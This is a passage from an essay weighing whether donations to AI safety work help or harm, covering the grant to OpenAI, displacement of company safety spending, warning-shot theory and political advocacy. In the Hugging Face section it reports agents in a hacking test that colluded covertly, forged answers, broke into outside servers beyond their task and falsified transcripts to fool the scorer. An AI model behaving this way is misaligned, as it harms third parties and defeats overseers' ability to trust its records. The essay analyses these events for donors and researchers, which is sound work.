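| Net assets at the end of the year | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Net assets without the grant | −$2.9 million | −$17.8 million |

So OpenAI could not have carried on exactly as it did. It would have had to find other money or spend less. (Its 2019 filing is no guide, because by then most of the work had moved into a for-profit company.)

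The relevant comparison for the $30 million grant is with OpenAI's figures for 2017 and 2018, because a small sum can matter a great deal to a young organisation. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), and at that rate the grant would last about eight hours.

### What OpenAI would have done without it

The best-informed defence comes from a commenter in an online discussion who appears to be Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. The commenter mentions rereading messages from 2016, going over the decision with Karnofsky and sitting on the board of another AI company, Vicarious. These details would fit Moskovitz, but they don't prove that he wrote the comments.

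This commenter sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start, and is certainly right, since it had already spent $11.2 million in 2016. The commenter thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised money sooner, and so set up its for-profit company before 2019. The original backers might instead have given more.

A critic replied that research is a gamble and more money buys more attempts. The critic supposed that each attempt costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). On the critic's invented odds, the chance of at least one success is 75% with that much money and 66% with $30 million less. The critic accepted that the difference would be small if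 OpenAI could have raised much more money anyway.

Someone who appears to be Moskovitz argued that OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere. He said that investors in AI laboratories pay for a good story and modest milestones, so OpenAI would only have needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation. He added that its founding backers had promised up to $1 billion.

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed how little that promise was worth. OpenAI says it received under $45 million in total donations from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Altman testified that Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter after he failed to get control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got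 just under $50 million. About $20 million of that came from Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. Moskovitz's foundation also donated, so part of the total may have been this grant.

Other donors would therefore have struggled to replace the $30 million, but investors might have done so. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation each put $50 million into one of OpenAI's earliest investment rounds, and the University of Michigan put in $20 million, according to The Next Web. Even then, the money was not guaranteed. Vinod Khosla sent his investors a letter apologising for how foolhardy the bet looked, Fortune (2026) reports.

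The grant may have slowed OpenAI down if, without it, OpenAI would have set up its for-profit company sooner. Investors eventually supplied far more money than donors did, and OpenAI had less reason to turn to them while donations covered its costs. It seems more likely that the grant paid for some extra experiments in 2017 and 2018 and sped OpenAI up a little, but the evidence is too weak to rule out that it had no effect or caused a small delay.

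Suppose the grant raised the chance that OpenAI would produce something like ChatGPT by 9 percentage points. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI ran from 1 to 16 weeks, so the grant would have sped up AI by an expected 0.6 to 10 days. At the previous section's invented penalty of 0.05 percentage points of risk per week, that adds at most about 0.07 points of risk. The grant would have done net good if Karnofsky's presence on the board lowered the risk by more than that.

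This counts only the money. Another commenter thought that the implied endorsement mattered more, because it encouraged people worried about AI to work at OpenAI. By this commenter's estimate, which is higher than most, such people sped up AI by six months to three years. The grant did not send most of them there, but if it caused just 2% of that speedup, that would be half a week to three weeks, more than the money itself caused. The same commenter still thought the grant was quite possibly the best that Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence that came with it.

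### What became of the board seat

ProPublica's records list Karnofsky as a director in each filing from 2017 to 2021. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff protested, and he came back within days on condition that the old board leave. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss him, were no longer listed in the next year's filing, so any influence the grant had bought on the board was gone.

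Critics take this as proof that the seat was worth little. Defenders reply that the dismissal might well have succeeded, and that a grant made in 2017 should be judged by what people could have expected at the time. They have a point, but the episode also revealed a weakness that a funder could have foreseen. The power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board very little control if the staff would leave too.

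The board seat may have done more good in quieter years. Someone who appears to be Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the board's agenda, but admitted that it is hard to tell what difference one director makes. Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but said the grant had secured a role in OpenAI's early decisions. He also thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. This last claim will probably never be settled, because nobody can observe that other company.

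### Donations, investments and introductions

People worried about AI also helped to start DeepMind and Anthropic, but mostly not with donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who was then one of MIRI's main donors. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2024 the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, bought a stake in Anthropic to hold it to its ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

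OpenAI is the exception, because it began as a charity. It arose partly from a conversation, retold by Hoffman, in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk that a dangerous AI would follow humans to Mars. The warning helped persuade Musk to act. In a June 2015 email to Musk, released at the trial and listed by The Verge (2026), Altman proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern it, including Moskovitz.

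Investments, donations and introductions differ in how much they change. Somebody else might have bought an investor's shares on similar terms, and any profit can later go to safety work. But the investor also gets richer if the developer grows quickly, which is a reason to distrust their views on whether it should. A donor gets no shares, and a donation to a charity may be harder to replace because investors can't buy into it. An introduction costs nothing and doesn't appear in any accounts, but it may matter most when few people will fund a strange new idea. The claim that safety donations created the AI race therefore applies mainly to OpenAI. Safety advocates' ideas and contacts had a wider influence, but withholding donations from today's research groups would not undo it.

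### How OpenAI changed

A donor who funds a developer for being careful is betting on how it will behave years later, when its AI becomes dangerous. OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. By August 2017, five months after the grant, its founders were discussing a for-profit arm. They created one in 2019 with a cap on investors' profits, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. In 2025, OpenAI converted the arm to an ordinary for-profit structure, still under the charity's oversight.

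OpenAI's official mission gave little warning of this. Its 2018 filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, describes a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI still used that phrase in its filing for 2023.

OpenAI's staff also changed. Amodei and Christiano, the funder's two advisers there, had both left by early 2021, and Amodei took several colleagues with him to found Anthropic. If OpenAI seemed careful in 2017 partly because of its staff, some of the people who made it seem so were no longer there.

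Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati and Musk, who brought the lawsuit, both now run rival companies. Altman told the court that he believes he is honest. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but a donor cannot judge from that verdict whether OpenAI is careful.

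OpenAI says its mission stayed the same but proved far more expensive than expected. Altman testified that after the company's software beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, the founders realised they needed hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars for computing power. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he said only a for-profit structure could raise the money. The charity still oversees the company and shares in its growth. OpenAI can also cite the halted GPT-6.1 Astra rollout and its promise to admit outside evaluators as evidence of caution. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that case, as does the fact that Altman runs both the charity and the company it oversees. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he would dismiss himself, he said he had "no present intent of doing so", according to The Mendocino Voice.

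The explanation about cost is believable, and it makes the problem worse for donors. If it is right, OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere in 2017, and any charity that wanted to stay at the frontier would have faced the same costs. The Allen Institute for AI, which began a year before OpenAI with a similar mission and comparable funding, is still a non-profit, but it no longer tries to match the largest companies' models. EleutherAI, another non-profit laboratory, turned down an investor who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its charitable status. It too has stopped trying to build the largest open models. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that funders now ask its director how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI".

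### How sure a donor has to be

A change in a developer's character does harm only if it leaves the developer more dangerous than the rivals it overtook. Suppose a gift raises a seemingly careful developer's chance of leading by 5 percentage points, at its rivals' expense. The risk is 10% if that developer leads and has stayed careful, 30% if it leads but has become reckless, and 20% if a rival leads. All these numbers are invented. The last column adds the effect of a two-week speed-up, at 0.05 percentage points of risk a week.

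| Chance that the developer becomes reckless | Change in total risk | With a two-week speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 points | −0.40 points |
| 25% | −0.25 points | −0.15 points |
| 50% | none | +0.10 points |
| 75% | +0.25 points | +0.35 points |

If the gift doesn't speed up development, the donor can be wrong about the developer up to half the time without the gift raising the risk overall. With a two-week speed-up, that limit falls to 40%. If the developer became only as dangerous as the others, at 20%, the gift would never raise the risk by changing who leads, and the only harm would be the weeks lost to the speed-up.

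It is hard to say which of these cases OpenAI fits. It is less tied to its founding promises than it was in 2017, but to show that the grant helped a reckless developer overtake a more careful one, a critic would have to show that OpenAI is more dangerous than Google, which owns DeepMind and would most likely have led without OpenAI. The break-ins of 2026 are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. There is better evidence that the grant slightly sped up the race than that it put the less careful company in front.

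### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

People who support careful developers believe that somebody will build very powerful AI soon whatever they do. Anthropic has long described itself as a bet that, if such systems are coming anyway, it is better for companies focused on safety to be among the leaders than to leave the field to others. Supporters say that safety researchers need to work with the strongest models, which only the leading developers have. They also say that the rest of the industry listens to people who build such models. In 2017, a commenter on Hoffman's post observed that MIRI had often struggled to get a hearing for ideas that people would take seriously from Google or Facebook.

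The events of 2026 give this some support. OpenAI's promise about evaluators followed Amodei's, and a small research charity would have been unlikely to get that response. Amodei's proposals for legislation also carry weight because they would apply to his own company.

However, several founders have now used the same reasoning. Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to be a safer alternative to DeepMind, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build a safer alternative to it, and Musk later started xAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the one its founders distrusted, but each also added a competitor, which makes the race riskier in some of the models described earlier. The belief that AI is coming anyway is also less secure because the people who hold it keep starting companies to build it.

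Supporters can answer that this argument applies to founding another developer, not to strengthening a careful one that already exists. That is fair, although the models of subsidies give mixed results on whether strengthening it makes everyone safer. In any case, an ordinary donor can now do little to help. Anthropic raises its money from investors, and someone who buys its shares on Nasdaq pays the previous owner, not the company. Donors are more likely to face the choice that Open Philanthropy faced in 2017 with a new laboratory that is still a charity, needs a few million dollars and has a reassuring mission statement.

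## Paying for work that companies would have done, and hiding warning signs

A donor can free up money in an AI developer's budget by funding a charity to do safety work that the company would otherwise have paid for. This is called displacement. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people in the effective altruism movement combined this worry with the argument that safety work can prevent the public failures that make companies and governments take the danger seriously. Both arguments depend on safety effort having an equilibrium, a level to which it tends to return after somebody pushes it up or down.

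### How companies decide what to spend on safety

AI companies profit from some safety work, because a model that harms people damages its maker's brand and can bring lawsuits or new regulation. A company will therefore pay for safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If a charity then does some of the same work, each extra dollar the company spends on safety earns less, so the company moves money from safety to capability until the two returns are equal again.

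Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on testing its agents for harmful actions, and a donor gives a non-profit $1 million to run the same kind of tests. Suppose also that each extra $1 million spent on testing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million, and each extra $1 million spent on capability raises it by 1 in a million.

| Share of the gift displaced | Extra testing | Extra money for capability | Chance of catastrophe |
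|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | none | falls by 10 |
| 40% | $600,000 | $400,000 | falls by 5.6 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $900,000 | falls by 0.1 |
| All | none | $1 million | rises by 1 |

The gift does net harm only if the company cuts its own safety spending by more than about 91% of the donation. But published work can free more money than it cost. If five developers would each have spent $1 million on these tests, but all use the non-profit's version instead, a $1 million gift frees $5 million for work on capabilities without improving safety.

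Even people who make this argument think the harm is small, because companies' safety budgets are small. A company that can raise billions from investors may not change its plans when it saves a million. A donor who trusts the company to act for humanity's good can count the saving as a benefit. For most donors, the greater danger is wasting money on work the company would have done anyway.

The risk of wasting donations is growing, because charities and companies increasingly do the same work. Companies are doing more and more of the research on making models safe, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the break-in gave them stronger commercial reasons to pay for it. A project that a developer would probably finish by itself within a few months is a poor use of a donation.

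A company has much less reason to prevent a disaster if the damage would exceed what the company is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from policy writer Dean Ball, in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion. Its owners could lose no more than that, so they had a financial reason to care about only 16% of the damage. A donor who pays to prevent the rest is unlikely to be replacing money the company would have spent.

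Outside work can also make a company spend more on safety, because a charity that discovers a new fault gives the company something to fix. If the charity fixes a known fault, the company no longer has to do so. Nobody knows which effect is larger across the field.

### How visible failures drive safety effort

The second argument is that safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more concerned, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces visible failures, and then concern and effort fall again. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the failures people can see. This level may be far too low if the worst faults are hidden, for example because a model behaves well only when it predicts that somebody will check.

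A gift can be wasted even if no company would have done the same work. By preventing some failures, it reduces the concern that would have led others to act. It does harm if their response would have done more good than the gift.

Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and also prevents a minor public failure. If that failure had a 10% chance of producing a law that lowers the risk by 2 points, preventing it loses an expected reduction of 0.2 points, and the project does net harm. At a 5% chance, the two effects cancel. If a later failure would produce the same law anyway, the project only delays the law.

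Supporters of the argument expect the harm to be slight, partly because a minor failure may lead a company to fix a fault that would have caused a larger scandal, and so a bigger warning, a year later. The argument also stops applying once AI systems are strong enough to take over, since nobody would be able to respond after a failure at that stage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The events of July 2026 are the best available test of this theory. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a store of software packages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood.

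Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to forge the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

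OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It later brought in the three investigators, presented its own findings at the Black Hat security conference and began making expensive changes to its procedures. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators.

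Within two days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or causing at least ten deaths. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

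The break-in was a visible failure that raised concern, and that concern led to more effort. The other half of the cycle, that fewer failures lead to less effort, is still a prediction. The break-in was also a large failure, and well-known earlier examples of AI agents cheating on tests had not produced a comparable response. If only large failures move legislators, a project that prevents small ones removes few useful warning signs.

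### Whether warnings lead to good policy

Four months later, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. It might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

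The break-in was also not the only reason for the new bills. Lieu and Moran cited the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models as well, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from the same week, was based on a draft its sponsors wrote in June. A donor who attributes both bills to the break-in would overestimate how much a failure can do to prompt legislation.

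Some of the people most worried about AI also doubt that failures will teach the right lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the poison. A society that doesn't understand the cause may respond to a warning with the wrong remedy. Their doubt is more credible because they want an international halt and would gain most if warnings reliably produced one.

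The theory's supporters answer that this is a reason to have good proposals ready before the next failure, which is one argument for funding advocacy. They may well be right, but then the value of a failure depends on preparation, and donors can fund that preparation without letting anything go wrong.

### Whether small failures are safe to tolerate

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which failures will stay small. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the same website, points out that air traffic controllers take every oddity seriously because disasters often consist of several minor malfunctions in a row. The break-in fits this pattern, because it required impossible tasks, a shared package store and exposed credentials, any of which would have looked trivial alone. Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and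 that another warning might not come in time.

An unfixed fault may also produce no warning. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the misbehaviour at OpenAI developed over months and that the company did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. During such a period the danger grows without raising public concern. If developers reward models for runs in which undetected cheating succeeded, they may also teach later models to cheat.

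There is also a moral objection to hiding warning signs. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the victims of the next failure probably won't have agreed either. An engineer who finds a weakness in a company's defences and keeps quiet, hoping a scandal will bring political change, exposes other people to harm for a result that may never come. If the public found out, it would have good reason to distrust later warnings from safety groups.

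The objection is much weaker against a donor who prefers to fund other work. Nobody can fund everything, and paying for treaty research instead of better containment doesn't conceal a known fault from anyone. Supporters of the theory want to lose as little safety as possible for each warning, and most of what they recommend is choosing to fund other work in this way.

Donors would also struggle to apply the theory, because the same project can prevent some failures and reveal others. Software that monitors AI agents may stop an attack so early that no outsider hears of it, or it may provide the records that let investigators explain the attack to the public. The outcome depends largely on whether the company has to report what it finds.

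Investigating such incidents can provide the warning without creating more victims. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace them to their causes, including any training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and to check whether the company's remedies would work. Donors already pay for some of this, since METR took no money from OpenAI for its part in the investigation. In a narrow sense, donations replaced company spending, because OpenAI could have hired a security firm. But a firm paid by OpenAI would have had more reason to please the company and less reason to publish its findings.

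### False reassurance

Safety work can also hide danger by making a product look safer than it is. A weak test, audit or certificate may lead a company to release a model, a customer to buy it or a legislator not to regulate it. This can happen even when the people who ran the test report the result honestly.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models would cause a serious accident if nobody monitored them, and close monitoring prevents half of these accidents. A developer that monitors all 100 models has 10 accidents. A donor then pays for a test, and the developer withdraws every model that fails and stops monitoring every model that passes. If the test catches 40% of the dangerous models, the other 12 cause accidents, which is worse than having no test. If it catches 60%, only 8 do. If the developer had kept monitoring the models that passed, even the weaker test would have reduced the number of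 accidents to 6, so the harm comes from ending the monitoring.

The break-in is a documented case in which safety evidence was wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsifications were small and aimed at the scoring program, not people. But anyone who judged those agents by their transcripts alone would have been assessing some actions that never happened.

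The investigation could reassure people too much. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of events. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or judge its planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They stated these limits openly, but a customer who hears only that outsiders investigated might conclude that somebody independent had approved the remedies.

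A company's safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will look for and how it will respond, can mislead in a similar way. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that lists of plausible disasters and their early signs leave out dangers that nobody has imagined. Laws can have the same weakness. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the bill could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the official standard and then stopping. Thierer is a critic of the bill, but its gap around internal testing gives his warning some support.

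Wei Dai's 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* extends the worry to research that does solve a problem. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back an AI until somebody solves it. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, while the problems that leaders don't understand remain. Dai therefore thinks making obscure problems understandable matters more than solving obvious ones.

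This depends on leaders delaying release until legible problems are solved. Critics reply that competition would push companies to release a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. If they are right, solving a legible problem makes the system safer without bringing its release closer.

### Work that escapes both problems

Some projects neither replace a company's spending nor hide warning signs. One example is research on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, provided it has no use in current products. Companies don't need this research to win customers next year, and it doesn't make the failures of current systems less visible. It could still help make AI more capable, and its benefits may come too late or never.

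Companies have little reason to fund research on verifying treaties, because it has little commercial value and doesn't prevent embarrassing incidents at AI developers. If countries agreed to limit AI training, each would need a way to check that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* by Joe Rogero, listed on the Alignment Research Feed in March 2026, is one example of this research.

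Neither exemption is permanent. Containing untrustworthy agents was a specialised research topic until a break-in made it an urgent need for OpenAI, and developers that want a joint slowdown may also start paying for verification. A donor therefore has to consider what companies are likely to fund by the time the work is finished, which may be two or three years after the gift.

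## Donations to campaigns, policy groups and political committees

A method for verifying a treaty is useful only if governments sign one, and several critics of research funding would rather fund the campaign for a treaty. Their main reason, as in the forum post on reckless developers, is that a law can bind both careful and reckless developers. But political work has opponents, and a failed campaign can make a good law harder to pass.

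American donors can choose between three main kinds of organisation. Ordinary charities can publish policy research and educate the public, and gifts to them are tax-deductible. Advocacy non-profits can lobby freely and do some election work without naming their donors. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on election advertisements but must disclose their donors. Public First, a network that wants stricter regulation, combines the non-profit Public First Action with three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

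### The case for advocacy over research

One donor, who published reviews of AI policy groups in 2024 and 2025, compared a gift to a vote, which changes the result only if the election would otherwise be tied. Similarly, money for research matters most if the field would otherwise fall just short of a solution. The donor guessed that making advanced AI reliably safe would cost about $100 billion and that the field would spend about $1 billion. Both guesses were very uncertain, so research still had some chance of succeeding. On these numbers, a dollar for policy would do about three times as much good as a dollar for research. Research would do more good per dollar only if it had close to a 50% chance of succeeding without government help.

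The donor admitted to choosing policy before building the model, and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that choice. The calculation therefore explains the donor's belief without testing it.

Advocacy also seemed short of money. Most grantmakers favoured technical research, and the donor was 90% confident that advocacy was more neglected than policy research too. Election campaigns are no longer short of money. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was little more than half that amount. Smaller advocacy groups may still need money. In 2025 the donor planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because nobody else seemed to be organising letters to Congress.

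The same donor did not expect a campaign for a pause to succeed but called it the least bad plan available. The donor also thought that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse. A donor can therefore prefer advocacy and still have considerable doubt about whether any particular advocate does good.

### Laws that only some developers obey

California's law on advanced AI took effect in early 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Charlie Bullock reports in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI has met this requirement with only a cursory document, while its competitors generally publish much more. California has no realistic way to make xAI publish a better one. Illinois will require outside audits, but each company will pay its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble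 as possible.

A government can also act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. The order slowed one developer, which had a reputation for being careful.

Opponents of regulation worry more about foreign developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August 2026 that "China's gonna win" if the United States tests models before release, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

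An example with invented numbers shows when each kind of unevenness does harm. Suppose a careful American developer and a reckless one each have a 40% chance of leading, and a foreign developer has a 20% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer leads and 30% if either of the others leads, so the overall risk is 22%. If both American developers obey it, a new law would cut the careful one's risk to 7% and the reckless one's to 20%.

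| Who obeys the law | Total risk if the lead doesn't change | Shift in the lead at which harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Both American developers | 16.8% | 31.5 points, to the foreign developer |
| Only the careful developer | 20.8% | 5.2 points, to the other two |

If both American developers obey the law, it does harm only if it raises the foreign developer's chance of leading from 20% to more than 51%. If the reckless American developer complies only on paper, a small drop in the careful one's chance of leading is enough for the law to do harm. In this example, weak enforcement at home is a greater danger than foreign competition. This is a reason to prefer campaigns for laws with inspectors and minimum standards over campaigns for whatever a legislature will pass.

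### The fight over the Trahan–Obernolte draft

In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft law that would partly establish such standards. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and would fine violators up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also let federal officials license auditors and set a minimum quality for the frameworks. In exchange, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

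Bullock called the draft bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged it harmful as written. No existing law of this kind uses the bill's phrase about development, so nobody can predict how many state laws the courts would strike down. The draft was also unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. A donor could therefore have done harm by funding efforts either to pass the bill or to defeat it.

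Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president is Carson of Public First, paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, complains that the advertisements left out the bill's safety provisions and linked the block on state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft bill but doubts that it would have passed even without the advertisements. He worries more that the next lawmaker with an unorthodox idea for making AI safe may now expect similar advertisements in response.

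Leicht sees two bets behind the campaign. Its organisers think that public concern will bring better offers later. They also want to keep the broad alliance, including labour unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, that defeated a ban on state AI laws in 2025. Most of those allies would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht considers both bets reasonable, but he objects that almost the whole movement has made the same ones.

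Carson answered that blocking state laws would be a "generational mistake", because states had protected the public while Congress stalled. More than 130 organisations, including Public Citizen and the service workers' union SEIU, also opposed the draft and asked Congress to reject it, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. ARI launched its advertisements a few days before the draft came out, which may partly explain why they did not cover its merits.

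The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. It would block fewer state laws but still stop states from requiring incident reports and audits, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the changes but objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. The revised bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the loss would be permanent. Hopes for better terms have been only partly met, and with so many groups opposed, nobody can say how much ARI's advertisements contributed.

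As a rough illustration, suppose the draft had a 10% chance of passing and would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Defeating it gives up an expected reduction of 0.1 points. If a better law would lower the risk by 2 points, the campaign does good if it raises that law's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points. The better law also has to take effect in time, and the chance that it won't is the main weakness of any strategy of waiting.

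### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

Voters in both parties want more AI regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The pollster David Shor found in the autumn that large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. But *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Mowshowitz) reports that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Most voters will therefore follow their party for other reasons, which leaves politicians a good deal of freedom on AI.

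Politicians are further apart. Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats campaigned against AI companies and data centres and won control of Congress, and that some see the result as a mandate to act against the industry. If this continues, a Republican who supports safety rules may look like a defector. That would make an AI law harder to pass, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto it.

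Donations to safety groups probably caused little of this divide. Voters were angry about data centres and jobs, and Democrats would have used that anger without any help. Public First has also tried to prevent a split. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But several of the Republicans it backed lost, and it did better with Democrats. As a result, the lawmakers who owe it something are now more heavily Democratic than it intended.

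Some Republicans still break with their party on AI regulation. Leading the Future, the main network opposed to strict regulation, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules. Lieu's kill-switch bill and Trahan's bill both have Republican co-sponsors.

### Whether safety money provokes counter-spending

Leicht warns that money that is too concentrated and visible will spur opponents to act. This matters more now that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised tens of billions of dollars to charity. So far, however, the industry has moved first. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First appeared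 months later to counter it. Safety donors may still have helped provoke the industry by supporting the state laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override.

The largest fight between the two was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. So nearly a quarter of Public First's midterm money went to a contest that may have made little difference to how the district's representative votes on AI. The contest may have had more influence on other state lawmakers, who saw that an AI law can attract millions of dollars in attacks and that somebody will pay to answer them.

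The industry's spending then provoked its own backlash. Public First raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which it credited to anger at such attacks. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested, and another major donor to Leading the Future said he would not give again. This suggests that visible spending can hurt either side. Leicht also writes that candidates who see so much money around an issue avoid talking about it.

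The November results show how hard it is to buy influence this way. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future chose many safe seats, so the comparison means little. The industry did badly in competitive races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI money together and found that the side it funded had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

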